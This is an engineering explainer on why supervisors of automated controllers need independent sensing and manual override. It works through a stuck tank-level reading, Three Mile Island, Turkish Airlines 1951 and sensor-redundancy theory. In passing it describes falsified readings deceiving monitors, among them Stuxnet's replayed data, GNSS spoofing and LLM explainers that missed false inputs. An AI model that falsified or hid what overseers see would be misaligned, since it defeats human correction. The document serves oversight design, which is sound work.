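# Independent sensing and manual override for people who supervise automated controllers

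## Why the person supervising a controller can be misled by it

Engineers provide independent sensing and manual override for people who supervise automatic equipment. Independent sensing is a measurement that reaches the person without passing through the automatic controls. Manual override lets the person take command of a valve, a pump or other equipment away from those controls. The person needs both because they usually see the equipment on a screen that the automation fills in, so a false reading inside the automation also appears on the screen.

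Engineers call the wider arrangement supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report from the US National Research Council, defines it strictly as an arrangement in which one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and actuators. The report's examples include aircraft, ships, power stations, chemical plants and robots. The supervisor, whom many sources call the "operator", plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary and learns from the result. This section concerns monitoring and intervening, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, calls the fundamental processes of oversight. Both are difficult because,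 as Sheridan and Hennessy briefly note, the supervisor "always sees and acts through the computer".

### The control loop and the two process models

An automatic control loop has four parts: the controlled process, sensors, an automated controller and actuators. The sensors measure the process, which is the physical thing being controlled. The controller, a device or a program, reads the sensors and commands the actuators without waiting for a person. The actuators (valves, pumps, motors, control surfaces) change the process, the sensors measure the change, and the cycle repeats.

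An example is a water tank with a floor area of 10 square metres. The water is 2.0 m deep and would overflow at 4.0 m. One pipe brings in 0.05 cubic metres (50 litres) a second and another carries the same amount away, so the level holds steady. A controller compares each level reading with a target of 2.0 m. It closes the inlet valve a little if the reading is above the target and opens it if the reading is below.

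The controller's calculation uses a number that stands for the depth of the water, so its result depends on that number being right. Leveson (2011), in the system safety textbook *Engineering a Safer World*, uses the term process model for a human or machine controller's current representation of the state of the process. Thomas (2018), who teaches Leveson's methods, divides the model into the current state, the ways that state can change, and the relationships that should hold among the variables. For the tank, these would be a level of 2.00 m, the rule that the level rises when more water enters than leaves, and the requirement that the level stay near its target. Feedback from the sensors keeps the level in the model up to date.

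A controller with a wrong process model can do harm even when all its components work as designed. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a chemical reactor whose computer operates two valves, one for catalyst and one for cooling water. Opening the catalyst valve while the water valve is shut is dangerous, but a correctly written program would do it if its process model wrongly showed the water valve as open.

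A supervisor acts as a second controller above the first and needs two process models. According to Leveson, the supervisor must keep track of both the process and the automated controller, including what target the controller is holding, what mode it is in and what it will do next. The two models can go wrong separately. In the likely account Leveson gives of one Airbus A320 crash, the crew had the wrong model of the controller and entered "33" for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that took the figure as a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. In the tank example, the supervisor has the opposite problem, understanding the controller perfectly but having the water level wrong.

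Supervisors once depended less on what a controller passed on, according to an account by the researcher Richard Cook that Leveson repeats. When controls were mechanical, operators stood near the machinery and could hear it and feel its vibration and heat. Gauges also gave them information beyond the readings. A train driver could tell from a flickering needle in the cab that the engine valves were opening and closing, that the gauge was still connected and that the needle was free to move. Electrical controls moved people further from the machinery, and computers moved them further still. Designers then had to decide in advance which facts about the process to display, and they sometimes chose badly. Several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, involved valve indicators wired to show the electrical power to the valve instead of its actual position.

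An indicator like that gives the supervisor misleading feedback, meaning information that does not match the process. The feedback looks the same to the supervisor whether the cause is a design error, as with those valves, a fault, or deliberate falsification.

### The tank with a stuck reading

Suppose now that the outlet pipe blocks while the controller's level reading is stuck at 2.00 m. Water still comes in at 0.05 cubic metres a second and none leaves. The level rises at the difference between the flows divided by the floor area:

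(0.05 − 0) ÷ 10 = 0.005 metres a second, or half a centimetre a second.

The water is 2.0 m below the rim, so the tank overflows after 2.0 ÷ 0.005 = 400 seconds, a little under seven minutes. The water passes 2.5 m after 100 seconds and 3.0 m after 200.

The screen shows the level reading, the target and the valve positions that the controller has commanded, but no measurement of the outflow. Throughout the 400 seconds, the plant looks normal to the supervisor. The level reading stays at 2.00 m, which matches the 2.0 m target, so the controller makes no correction and the inlet valve stays where it was. If the program bases its high-level alarm on the same reading, the alarm also stays silent, wherever the plant's engineers have set the threshold.

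Neither fault would cause this alone. If the level reading were working, the controller would respond to the blockage by closing the inlet, and an attentive supervisor might wonder why. A stuck reading with a clear outlet would happen to be correct for as long as the flows balanced. The second case is more worrying because the reading could have stuck days before the blockage without any change on the screen.

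The reading also misleads the supervisor because it sticks at a believable value. If it had dropped to zero or vanished, the supervisor would know something was wrong with it. Leveson describes a nuclear plant that replaced an analogue alarm display with a digital one on the grounds that both did the same job. The old display went blank when it failed, but the new one froze, and the operators did not immediately notice that it had stopped working.

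Past experience makes a supervisor easier to mislead. Sheridan and Hennessy distinguished a supervisor's trust in a system's performance from trust in the system's reports about that performance. They observed that people's behaviour depends on how trustworthy they perceive the system to be, regardless of how trustworthy it is. Supervisors come to trust a level reading that has been right for years, and when it sticks, it looks the same as it did when it was correct.

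### Why watching harder, or explaining more, does not help

The best-known account of the monitor's difficulties is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She points out that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job. The operator must therefore know what correct behaviour would look like at each moment, which is hard in, for example, a batch process whose variables follow a planned path over time. The computer may also weigh more factors, and faster, than anyone can follow, so a person can judge at most whether its decisions look acceptable. People also cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". More than three decades later,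 Strauch reused her title for a tribute and judged the issues still unresolved.

Most of the difficulties Bainbridge describes concern human limits, which experiments on monitoring have since measured. The tank example shows a difficulty that would remain even without those limits. A supervisor who never tired, knew the plant thoroughly and could redo the controller's arithmetic in real time would still read 2.00 m and find the arithmetic correct.

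For the same reason, showing the supervisor more of the controller's reasoning does not help much, though there is a reasonable case for doing so. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that displays show, in real time, the data an automated system is analysing, the methods it applies and its confidence in the results. Seeing the computation can temper users' overconfidence when the output matches their expectations, and can help them find where the system's analysis differs from their own when it does not. Such a display would reveal many real faults, such as a target typed as 20 m instead of 2.0 m.

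With the stuck reading, the display would show something like a level of 2.00 m, a target of 2.0 m, a difference of zero, and no valve movement required. Each step follows from the one before, but the level is wrong, and the supervisor cannot check it by reading how the controller got from its inputs to its command. More detail would help the supervisor understand the controller, which they already understood correctly, but would not correct their mistaken belief about the tank. A confidence figure might make matters worse. If the program estimates confidence from how much the readings scatter, it would report high confidence in a stuck reading, which has no scatter.

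In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) fed false demand readings to a simulated electricity-grid controller with language models attached to explain it. They tested only one size of error. None of 30 fluent explanations flagged a problem.

A good explanation lists all the inputs, and one of them might reveal the fault. If the tank's display showed a measured outflow of zero next to a steady level and an open inlet, a supervisor could see that the three are inconsistent. But the supervisor would have caught the fault just as well from an outflow meter with no explanation attached, because the outflow measurement is what reveals it.

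### Leveson's two requirements

Leveson diagrams a person supervising an automated controller. Ordinary lines run from the sensors through the controller to the person, and from the person through the controller to the actuators. Dotted lines connect the person directly to the sensors and actuators. She says a person acting as a backup for the automation may need direct access to the actuators, while a person monitoring it needs direct input from the sensors to detect when it is "confused" and giving incorrect information about the process.

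She argues for the sensor line by asking how human monitors will know that the computer is wrong "if the only information they have comes from that computer." She allows that people can notice a few failures, such as the computer going completely dead, without another source. For the rest, she holds that people cannot monitor a thing's performance with information that depends on the thing itself. Bainbridge had raised the same question in 1983 and relayed one practical answer, which was to show the main process values on directly wired displays and keep software displays for the finer quantitative detail.

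If the supervisor's information all comes through the controller, a fault in the controller can falsify all of it. This argument rests mostly on the structure of the loop and needs little data to be convincing, but Leveson gives an example. On several occasions, the computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, indicated that the United States was under nuclear attack. The people on duty found that the computers were wrong by directly contacting the satellites and radars, which were working and had detected no missiles. Leveson adds that many such direct inputs were disappearing when she wrote, because people assumed that computer displays were enough.

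The other dotted line, to the actuators, matters once the tank's supervisor finds out what is happening and needs to shut the inlet. Normally the supervisor would do this on the same screen, and the controller would pass the command to the valve. But if the level reading froze because the program had stopped processing its inputs, the program may have stopped passing on commands too. If it is still running, it may move the valve back to the position it has calculated, because its reading shows the level on target. A manual override therefore has to take the valve out of the controller's control, since the controller can lose or reverse any command sent through it.

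The two requirements can also be used to quickly test vague claims about human oversight. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that people use the phrase "human in the loop" to suggest safety without saying what the human does. They would rather ask what the people involved can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any meaningful effect. The tank's supervisor is in the loop in any ordinary sense and has 400 seconds to intervene, but can see nothing that would prompt them to do so.

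Meeting both requirements gives the supervisor direct lines to the sensors and actuators, which make a successful intervention possible but do not guarantee one. Leveson herself is doubtful about people as backups, because someone who has not been controlling the process has an out-of-date model of it and less practised skills, and needs time to work out what is happening.

"Direct input from the sensors" helps when the sensor works and the controller mishandles its signal, but not when the sensor itself fails. Suppose the tank's level sensor is a float. If the program freezes, a separate dial wired to the float would show the water climbing past 2.5 m while the screen still read 2.00 m. But if the float jams, the dial also reads 2.00 m, and the supervisor has even less reason to worry because the two instruments agree. The supervisor needs an independent channel, which is a path from sensor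 to display that does not share with the controller any part whose failure could falsify both readings. To guard against a jammed float, that channel needs its own sensor. The supervisor cannot find out whether the dial and the screen share a float by comparing their readings.

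## Tracing where each displayed value comes from

A wiring diagram can show whether the tank's dial and screen take their readings from the same float. Anyone who designs or judges a supervisor's display should therefore begin by tracing each value on it to its source, which takes five steps.

1. List the hazards, meaning the states of the process that could lead to a loss. For the tank, this is water rising to the rim.
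2. For each hazard, list the values a supervisor would use to judge whether the controller is keeping the process away from it. Include any that the screen lacks.
3. Take one value at a time and follow it back from the screen to the physical process, writing down every device and program on the way. A typical path runs from the screen through a network, the control program, an input card and a cable to the sensor.
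4. Write down where the path ends. It may end at the quantity named on the screen, at some other quantity, or at a number inside a program. Note how old the value can be, and which parts of the path the controller also uses.
5. Check the result on the equipment. Someone can lift the tank's float by hand and watch which displays move.

The direction of tracing matters because an engineer who works from the sensors to the screen will find a display for every sensor, but will miss any displayed value that doesn't come from a sensor.

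### Using hazard analysis to decide what to trace

People listing the values a supervisor needs tend to copy what the screen already shows. A hazard analysis gives them a list that does not depend on the screen. STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) fits best here. Leveson developed it because, she argues, older techniques assume that accidents come from failed components.

*A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions* (Thomas, 2018) gives a real case of the chemical reactor problem described earlier. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the touchdown sensors sent a momentary signal, and the software shut down the engines as designed.

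An STPA analyst first identifies the accidents and hazards, then draws the control structure, a diagram of the controllers with the commands they give and the feedback they receive. The analyst next goes through each command and asks how it could be unsafe. Thomas gives four ways:

- the command does not come when safety requires it
- it comes when it does harm
- it comes too early or too late
- it stops too soon or goes on too long

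The obvious unsafe case for the tank's command "close the inlet valve" is the controller failing to give it while the water is rising.

The analyst then looks for causes around the control loop. On the feedback side, the sensor may work badly, the measurement may be inaccurate, or the information may be wrong, late or missing. On the command side, the command may not arrive, the actuator may fail, or another controller may give a conflicting command. For the tank, the causes on the feedback side are a jammed float, a delayed signal and a frozen program, and the analyst then has to trace which displayed values each would affect.

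The same analysis, applied to the supervisor, produces the list for step 2. Thomas describes a project with General Motors on cars that park themselves. One unsafe action was the driver not braking when the computer had failed to react to an obstacle. The analysts traced this to the driver's beliefs about whether the parking system is on, whether it is reacting properly, and whether there is an obstacle in the car's path. They then looked for how a driver could be mistaken about each one. For instance, a driver might briefly grab the steering wheel and not realise that this had switched the system off.

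The tank's supervisor relies on three similar beliefs: that the controller is running, that it is responding properly, and that the water is not rising. For each belief, the supervisor needs information that would change if the belief became false. A driver can check for an obstacle by looking out of the window, but a supervisor in a control room has only the level reading to show whether the water is rising.

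The control structure in STPA is a diagram of functions, so it does not replace the trace. A single arrow labelled "level" can stand for a float, a cable, an input card and a program, and two arrows that look separate may start at the same float. STPA helps people choose which arrows to investigate, but they need the wiring diagrams and the program to find out what each arrow represents.

### What the trace can reveal

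A completed trace can reveal six kinds of misleading feedback.

- A command shown as if it were a result. The tank's screen displays the inlet valve opening that the controller has ordered. If the valve jams, the displayed figure still changes with every order.
- A sensor shared with the controller. The tank's high-level alarm uses the controller's level reading, so a jammed float defeats both.
- A sensor in the wrong place. The reading is correct, but for somewhere other than where the hazard is, as in the Merrimack Valley gas explosions of 2018, where regulators sensed the pressure in an old main that workers had cut off.
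- An old value shown as current. The frozen alarm screen in the previous section is one case. Another is the alarm printer at Three Mile Island, which fell more than two hours behind events during the accident.
- A value calculated from a model. Suppose the tank's program displays an outflow that it works out from the depth of water, using a formula for a clear pipe. With the pipe blocked and the water at 2.0 m, it would still display 0.05 cubic metres a second.
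- A value that someone can falsify on the way, as the Stuxnet malware did when it played recorded normal readings to the operators of Iranian centrifuges while sabotaging the machines.

A value can belong to more than one of these kinds. The calculated outflow also depends on the controller's float, so it would be wrong if the float jammed, even if the pipe were clear. The trace can show only where an intruder could falsify a value, which is at any device on the path that they could reprogram or replace.

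### Three Mile Island: a light that showed a command

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The steam generators carried heat away from the reactor, so without that water the reactor's own cooling water heated up and expanded. A relief valve opened to let off the pressure, as designed, and the reactor shut down automatically after eight seconds. At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping through it.

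At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel was supposed to show the state of a valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need for Change* (1979), found that the light showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off. The operators concluded that the valve had closed, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Anyone who traced the light back from the panel would have found that its signal came from the valve's electrical supply and not from the moving part of the valve.

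About two minutes into the accident, two large emergency cooling pumps started automatically and began forcing some 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the system. Less than three minutes later, an operator, Edward Frederick, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute. The Commission concluded that the reactor core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

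He did so because a different instrument, which was working, showed the water level rising in the pressurizer. The pressurizer is a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. It is normally about half full of water, and operators control the system's pressure through the steam above the water. Their instructors had taught them not to let the tank fill completely, because without steam the pressure is hard to control and equipment may be damaged. Frederick later told the Commission that he had thought the emergency pumps were adding too much water.

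The level rose at first because the pumps were adding water faster than the valve was losing it, and the water was warming and expanding. Between five and six minutes into the accident, the falling pressure allowed water in the reactor to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, so the level there rose as the reactor emptied. The operators took this as further evidence of too much water and began draining some off. In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity. The water fell below the top of the core, and the Commission estimated that the metal casing failed on around 90 per cent of the fuel rods.

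The pressurizer gauge was in effect a sensor in the wrong place. It measured the pressurizer's level correctly, but the operators were using it to judge how much water was in the reactor. Someone tracing the reading only to look for faulty instruments would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, they would have had to compare what the sensor measured with the hazard, which was an uncovered core.

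The operators also had evidence about the relief valve that did not depend on the valve's electrical supply. A sensor measured the temperature of the drain pipe below the valve, and one emergency procedure listed 200°F (93°C) as a sign that the valve was open. The recorded temperature reached 285°F (141°C). But this valve or another had been leaking slightly before the accident, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings around 200°F in normal operation. He thought the higher reading came from heat left over from the valve's brief opening. More than 100 alarms also went off early in the accident, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

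How much of the accident was due to the light is debatable. The Commission gave more weight to poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to pass on earlier warnings. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because the pressurizer level was rising. That plant was running at only 9 per cent power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors then urged it to send operators clear instructions, but it had sent none by the time of the Three Mile Island accident 13 months later. Still, the Commission judged that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had realised the valve was open, because they could have closed a backup valve in the same line. A light showing the valve's real position would have given them a good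 chance of doing so.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers lists the lack of a valve position indicator among the accident's root causes and says that a command to close was an inadequate substitute for one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made a rule requiring a direct indication in the control room of whether relief and safety valves are open or closed. Under its 1980 post-accident requirements, plants could use either a reliable detector of the valve's position or a reliable indication of flow in the discharge pipe. Either would have exposed the stuck valve. Measuring flow can also reveal a valve that leaks in its closed position.

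### Turkish Airlines 1951: two altimeters and one autothrottle

Thirty years later, the crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 noticed that a sensor was faulty but did not know which part of the automation was using it. The Boeing 737-800, flying from Istanbul, lost speed on its approach to Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 and crashed about 1.5 km short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

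The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal's return from the ground. The left one supplied the captain's display and the right one supplied the first officer's. The Dutch Safety Board found in *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) that the left one also supplied the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically. The autothrottle would switch to the right altimeter only if the left one marked its own reading as unusable.

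During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet. Valid readings for an aircraft standing on the ground run from −2 to −6 feet, so −8 was impossible, but it lay within the range the altimeter could report, and the altimeter marked it as normal. The autothrottle has a landing mode that reduces the engines to idle below 27 feet. With the flaps out and the aircraft starting down from 2,000 feet, the other conditions for that mode were also met, and the engines went to idle. The right-hand autopilot, which was in use, had the correct height. It kept the aircraft on its descent path by raising the nose, and the aircraft slowed down.

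The crew could see much of this. The captain's display showed −8 feet, while the first officer's showed the correct height. Several false landing gear warnings had sounded earlier, and after one of them the captain had said "radio altimeter". A third pilot, on board to observe a training flight, mentioned a radio altimeter failure a little over a minute before the stall warning, and the captain acknowledged it. Both displays also showed "RETARD" for the autothrottle. But the altimeter had triggered no fault warning. "RETARD" also appears for a different mode, which pilots expect in a descent and in which the autothrottle still protects the aircraft's speed.

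The displays did not show which altimeter the autothrottle was using, and none of the pilots' manuals or training documents covered it. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Board, Dekker (2009) found that the documents could lead a crew to believe that selecting the right-hand autopilot and its flight computer, as this crew had done, would protect them from a fault in the left altimeter.

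Boeing knew about the connection. In 2004 it added a warning to a guide that crews and mechanics consult before departure, advising them not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for the approach and landing if a radio altimeter is not working. The left altimeter had seemed to be working before this flight, so the crew had no reason to open the guide. Also in 2004, Boeing's safety reviewers considered two reports of the autothrottle entering its landing mode too early, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. They decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. But the pilots had not been told the one fact that would have explained those warnings. The results of a trace need to reach the people at the controls as well as the designers.

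The Board and Dekker disagree about the crew's part. Both displays gave the correct airspeed throughout. The airspeed fell below the selected 144 knots at about 750 feet, and the stall warning came 24 seconds later at 460 feet. The Board listed the failure to monitor speed as one of the causes, and said the crew should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing to land. Dekker found no persuasive evidence of a rushed approach. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above its descent path, so it needed to lose height and speed, and for about 70 seconds the crew wanted the engines at idle. After that, the aircraft should have stopped slowing down, and the crew had to notice that it hadn't while they were busy with the landing checklist. Dekker's account seems more useful to a designer because it explains why three qualified pilots missed a correct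 reading. The two investigations agree that the crew could not have known about the left altimeter's link to the autothrottle.

When the stall warning came, the thrust levers went forward, but the autothrottle was still on and pulled them back to idle as the captain took over. The levers reached full thrust nine seconds after the warning, too late to recover.

Boeing had by then introduced software that compared the two altimeters and blocked the landing mode if they differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use it. Tests after the accident showed that even the new software did not always prevent the unwanted mode. They also showed that one manufacturer's autothrottle acted on heights that the altimeter had marked as unusable, although the autothrottle was designed to ignore them. An engineer tracing that signal on paper would have missed this,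 which is a good reason to check a trace on the equipment.

### The trace table for the tank

The table below applies the procedure to the tank and to two proposed additions, the calculated outflow and the separately wired dial. The last two columns show what the supervisor would see after the outlet blocks, the first for a jammed float and the second for a frozen program that leaves its last values on the screen.

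| Value | Path back from the display | Where the path ends | Outlet blocked, float jammed | Outlet blocked, program frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Screen, control program, input card, cable, float | Height of the float | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |
| High-level alarm | Screen, control program, input card, cable, float | Height of the float | Silent | Silent |
| Target level | Screen, control program | A number that someone typed in | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
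| Inlet valve opening | Screen, control program | The controller's own command | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Calculated outflow (proposed) | Screen, control program, input card, cable, float | Height of the float, put through a formula | 0.05 cubic metres a second | 0.05 cubic metres a second |
| Dial (proposed) | Dial, separate cable, float | Height of the float | 2.00 m | Rising, past 2.5 m after 100 seconds |

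The calculated outflow would not help with either fault. When the float is jammed, every entry is the same as on a normal day, because four of the six paths end at that float and the other two end at numbers inside the program.

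## Choosing which quantities to measure independently

Four of the six paths in the tank's trace ended at the same float. Few plants could afford to fix this by measuring every displayed value a second time, and each added instrument needs maintenance and takes some of the supervisor's attention. A designer therefore has to choose a few quantities, starting from the list of hazards.

### Starting from the hazard

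For each hazard, the designer can look for the quantity that must change as the hazard approaches, whatever the cause. For an overflowing tank, that is the water level. A flow meter on the outlet would detect a blocked outlet, but its reading would stay close to normal if the inlet valve jammed wide open. A position sensor on the inlet valve would detect the jam but not the blockage. The level rises in both cases, and also if a burst pipe overhead pours water into the tank, a cause that no drawing of the control loop would include.

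Measuring the outcome is more useful than measuring the command. At Three Mile Island, replacing the command light with a true position indicator would have revealed only the one stuck valve, while measuring the water above the core would have revealed any loss of water, through that valve or anywhere else.

One drawback of measuring outcomes is that they change later than their causes. When the outlet blocks, the outflow stops at once, but the level takes 100 seconds to rise from 2.0 m to 2.5 m. A supervisor who sees the level rising also knows to shut the inlet but not which pipe to inspect. Once the outcome is measured independently, a second independent measurement nearer the likely cause can be worth the money.

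How quickly the hazard develops also limits the choice. A worker who lowered a dipstick into the tank every hour would have an independent measurement of the level, but it could come too late, because the tank can overflow in 400 seconds.

### How nuclear guidance sorts instruments by decision

The nuclear industry has the most developed rules for making this choice. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued revisions of its Regulatory Guide 1.97 that listed each variable a plant should monitor during an accident. In 2006, another revision replaced the list with criteria from an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standard. The NRC's *Criteria for Accident Monitoring Instrumentation for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) announced the current revision, which endorses the standard's 2016 edition with some exceptions and clarifications.

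The criteria sort variables by the decision they serve. The first five types in the table follow the summary of the 2002 edition in *BWR Application to RG 1.97 Revision 4* (BWR Owners' Group, 2007), a report for owners of boiling water reactors. IEEE (2016) extended the standard to severe accidents, partly because of the Fukushima disaster, and type F covers the instruments for such accidents. The last column gives rough equivalents for the tank.

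| Type | What operators use the variable for | Equivalent for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A | Taking a planned manual action that safety requires and no automatic system performs | Level, if the supervisor must shut the inlet by hand at 3.0 m |
| B | Judging whether critical safety functions, such as cooling the core, are working | Level, to judge whether the water is staying within bounds |
| C | Seeing that a barrier against radioactive release has failed or may fail | Level, on a scale that continues up to the rim |
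| D | Checking the performance of individual safety systems | Measured position of the inlet valve after an emergency closure |
| E | Estimating how much radioactive material has escaped | Depth of water on the floor |
| F | Managing an accident after fuel damage | A reading that still works once the floor has flooded |

Sorting by decision has a practical advantage over sorting by accident. An older version of the NRC guide says that operators may at first have difficulty telling which accident is happening, which is why designers made the earliest safety actions automatic. A type B reading is useful before anyone has diagnosed the accident, because an operator can see that the core is losing water without knowing where the water is going.

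The *AP1000 Design Control Document* applies the scheme to a highly automated Westinghouse reactor. It lists no type A variables, because the design relies on no planned manual actions with the safety systems in the accidents its engineers analysed. It keeps the other types, partly in case an accident develops differently from the analysis. Automating a task removes one reason to measure a quantity, but the supervisor still needs to see whether the automation has succeeded.

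The same document ranks instruments in three categories. For category 1, operators must still receive the information after any single failure, and the instruments need emergency power and a display that staff can reach immediately. Category 3 instruments are good commercial equipment without those guarantees. Only the main variables of types A, B and C belong in category 1, and instruments that monitor individual safety systems can be category 2 at most, so the strongest protection goes mostly to measurements of the outcome.

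A draft of NRC's *Guidance on Application of Regulatory Guide 1.97* (2015) accepts lower-ranked category 3 indicators even for relief valve position, the reading that was missing at Three Mile Island. This applies to boiling water reactors, a different design from the one at Three Mile Island. The plant must justify the choice with its own evaluation and must still meet the post-accident rule on direct indication.

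The AP1000 document calls for direct measurement of the variable wherever practicable. It allows an indirect measurement only when analysis shows that the information is unambiguous. The pressurizer level at Three Mile Island would have failed that test, because it could rise whether the reactor had too much water or too little. The tank's outflow is a similarly ambiguous measure of its depth. A fuller tank drains faster, so an engineer could calculate the depth from the outflow. But if the outlet is blocked, the outflow is zero and the formula gives a depth of zero, even if the tank is full.

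The NRC's draft guidance allows flow instruments to substitute for a direct measurement of the water level in certain drainage sumps, on four conditions. Small leaks must not expose the instruments to harsh conditions. Large leaks must fill the sumps and shut their drain lines so quickly that nobody needs the measurement. Pressure and temperature readings must also be able to reveal the leak. The flow instruments must neither start a safety system nor prompt an operator to start one. In other words, an indirect measurement is acceptable where other instruments can detect the hazard and no urgent decision depends on that measurement.

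Type C variables need range more than precision. The AP1000 document specifies scales that extend beyond what the safety analysis predicts, up to four times the design pressure for a steel containment building, but does not require high accuracy or a fast response. These looser requirements for accuracy and speed make a second instrument cheaper. The tank's controller may need the level to the nearest centimetre, but a backup gauge that was 10 cm out would still give ample warning if its scale extended above 3 m.

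A plant can give its supervisor a familiar gauge for everyday use without feeding it from the controller's sensor. The NRC's draft guidance recommends that plants use the same instruments for accidents as for normal operation where practicable, presumably so that operators know them well. This seems to conflict with independence, but the guidance also allows a different sensor to supply the same variable to the same display.

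All of this is engineering judgement, and the industry has had to extend its rules after accidents they did not cover. Adding a second measurement means that two displays can disagree. If that could leave operators unsure which is right, the AP1000 document requires a further independent channel, which may measure the same variable or a different one with a known relationship to it.

### How many false readings a set of sensors can tolerate

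Control theorists have worked out how many sensors it takes to notice a false reading, and how many to correct for it. Their results concern the state of the process, meaning the numbers that fully describe it at one moment. For the tank, that is a single number, the level. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, used this model:

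x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, and the matrix A describes how it changes from one time step to the next. The list of sensor readings is y, and C gives the readings that accurate sensors would produce. The last term, e, is the error in each reading, which is zero for an accurate sensor and can take any value for a faulty or falsified one. It therefore covers both a jammed float and an attacker's forgery. At most q sensors are wrong, and nobody knows which ones.

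False readings go undetected when the full set of readings matches what some other state would have produced. This requires an error in every sensor that would read differently in the two states. If every two states would differ in more than q sensors, then errors in q sensors cannot go undetected. An equivalent test is whether the remaining sensors still determine the state no matter which q are removed.

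Recovering the true state takes more sensors than detecting a fault. Suppose a tank has two level gauges, reading 2.0 m and 3.0 m, and one is wrong. The supervisor knows there is a fault, but either level could be the true one. A third gauge identifies the true level if only one of the three is wrong. In general, if two states differ in only 2q sensors, q wrong sensors could make either state produce the same readings, with half of those 2q sensors matching one state and half matching the other. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the state can be recovered despite q wrong sensors exactly when any two states differ in more than 2q sensors, which means that the state can still be worked out after any 2q sensors are removed.

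*Linear system security* (2017) expresses both limits with one number, the security index, which is the smallest number of sensors that an attacker must falsify to escape detection. In its example, seven sensors have an index of 5. Up to four false readings are always detectable, but the true state is certain to be recoverable only if two or fewer are false. A better arrangement of seven sensors could allow recovery with three false readings, which is the maximum because recovery always needs a majority of sound sensors. Fawzi and colleagues assumed that the same sensors stay wrong throughout. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) dropped that assumption and reached the same maximum.

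Two gauges are enough if the supervisor can respond safely to a disagreement without knowing which gauge is correct. For example, if shutting the tank's inlet for an hour does no harm, the supervisor can shut it whenever the gauges disagree. If neither reading is safe to ignore, the supervisor needs to know which one is correct.

These counts are a minimum, since the theory assumes a linear process, an exactly known model and no noise. The tank meets none of these conditions. Its outflow is not proportional to depth, and a blocked outlet makes the model wrong just when it is needed. Noise can mask small errors, so someone has to set a threshold for flagging discrepancies. The counts also assume that sensors fail separately, although a shared cause can make several wrong at once.

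Trusted sensors reduce the total number of sensors required. In the proof, errors can then fall only on the other sensors, so the designer removes any q or 2q of those and keeps the trusted ones. With one trusted level gauge, the tank's supervisor can find the true level however many other gauges are wrong. In a larger process, a trusted sensor helps only with the part of the state that affects its reading. For example, power grid operators estimate the voltages across a whole network from many meters. If an attacker could falsify every unprotected meter, the protected ones would have to determine all the voltages alone. An estimate made at a single moment would then need at least as many protected measurements as there are unknowns.

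An outside reference can also reveal errors that comparing the existing measurements cannot. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated groups of drones that check their satellite positions against the measured distances between them. A forged signal that shifts every reported position by the same amount leaves the distances between those positions unchanged. One published detection method flagged a slow shift of this kind only 1.7 per cent of the time, below its 5 per cent rate of false alarms. The shift became detectable once some drones had a position reference that did not rely on satellites.

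However, the reference itself could drift, which limited how slow a shift it could be used to detect. In Park and Yoo's simulations, each extra centimetre per second of possible reference drift raised the speed of the slowest detectable shift by about 2.7 centimetres per second.

### Two flow meters on the tank

Drift is also the weakness of a tempting alternative to a second level gauge. Suppose the plant fits one flow meter to the inlet and another to the outlet, both independent of the controller. A program can then calculate the level from a starting value:

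new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area

Adepu and Mathur (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, used the same relationship at a working water treatment testbed in Singapore. Their program compared the calculated level with the measured one and raised an alarm if the average difference was too large. They also describe an attack much like the tank's stuck reading, in which the attacker held one tank's level reading at 790 mm while the water fell. As a result, the controller later started a pump that soon ran dry. A downstream flow meter showed the flow falling to zero, and the pump became noisy.

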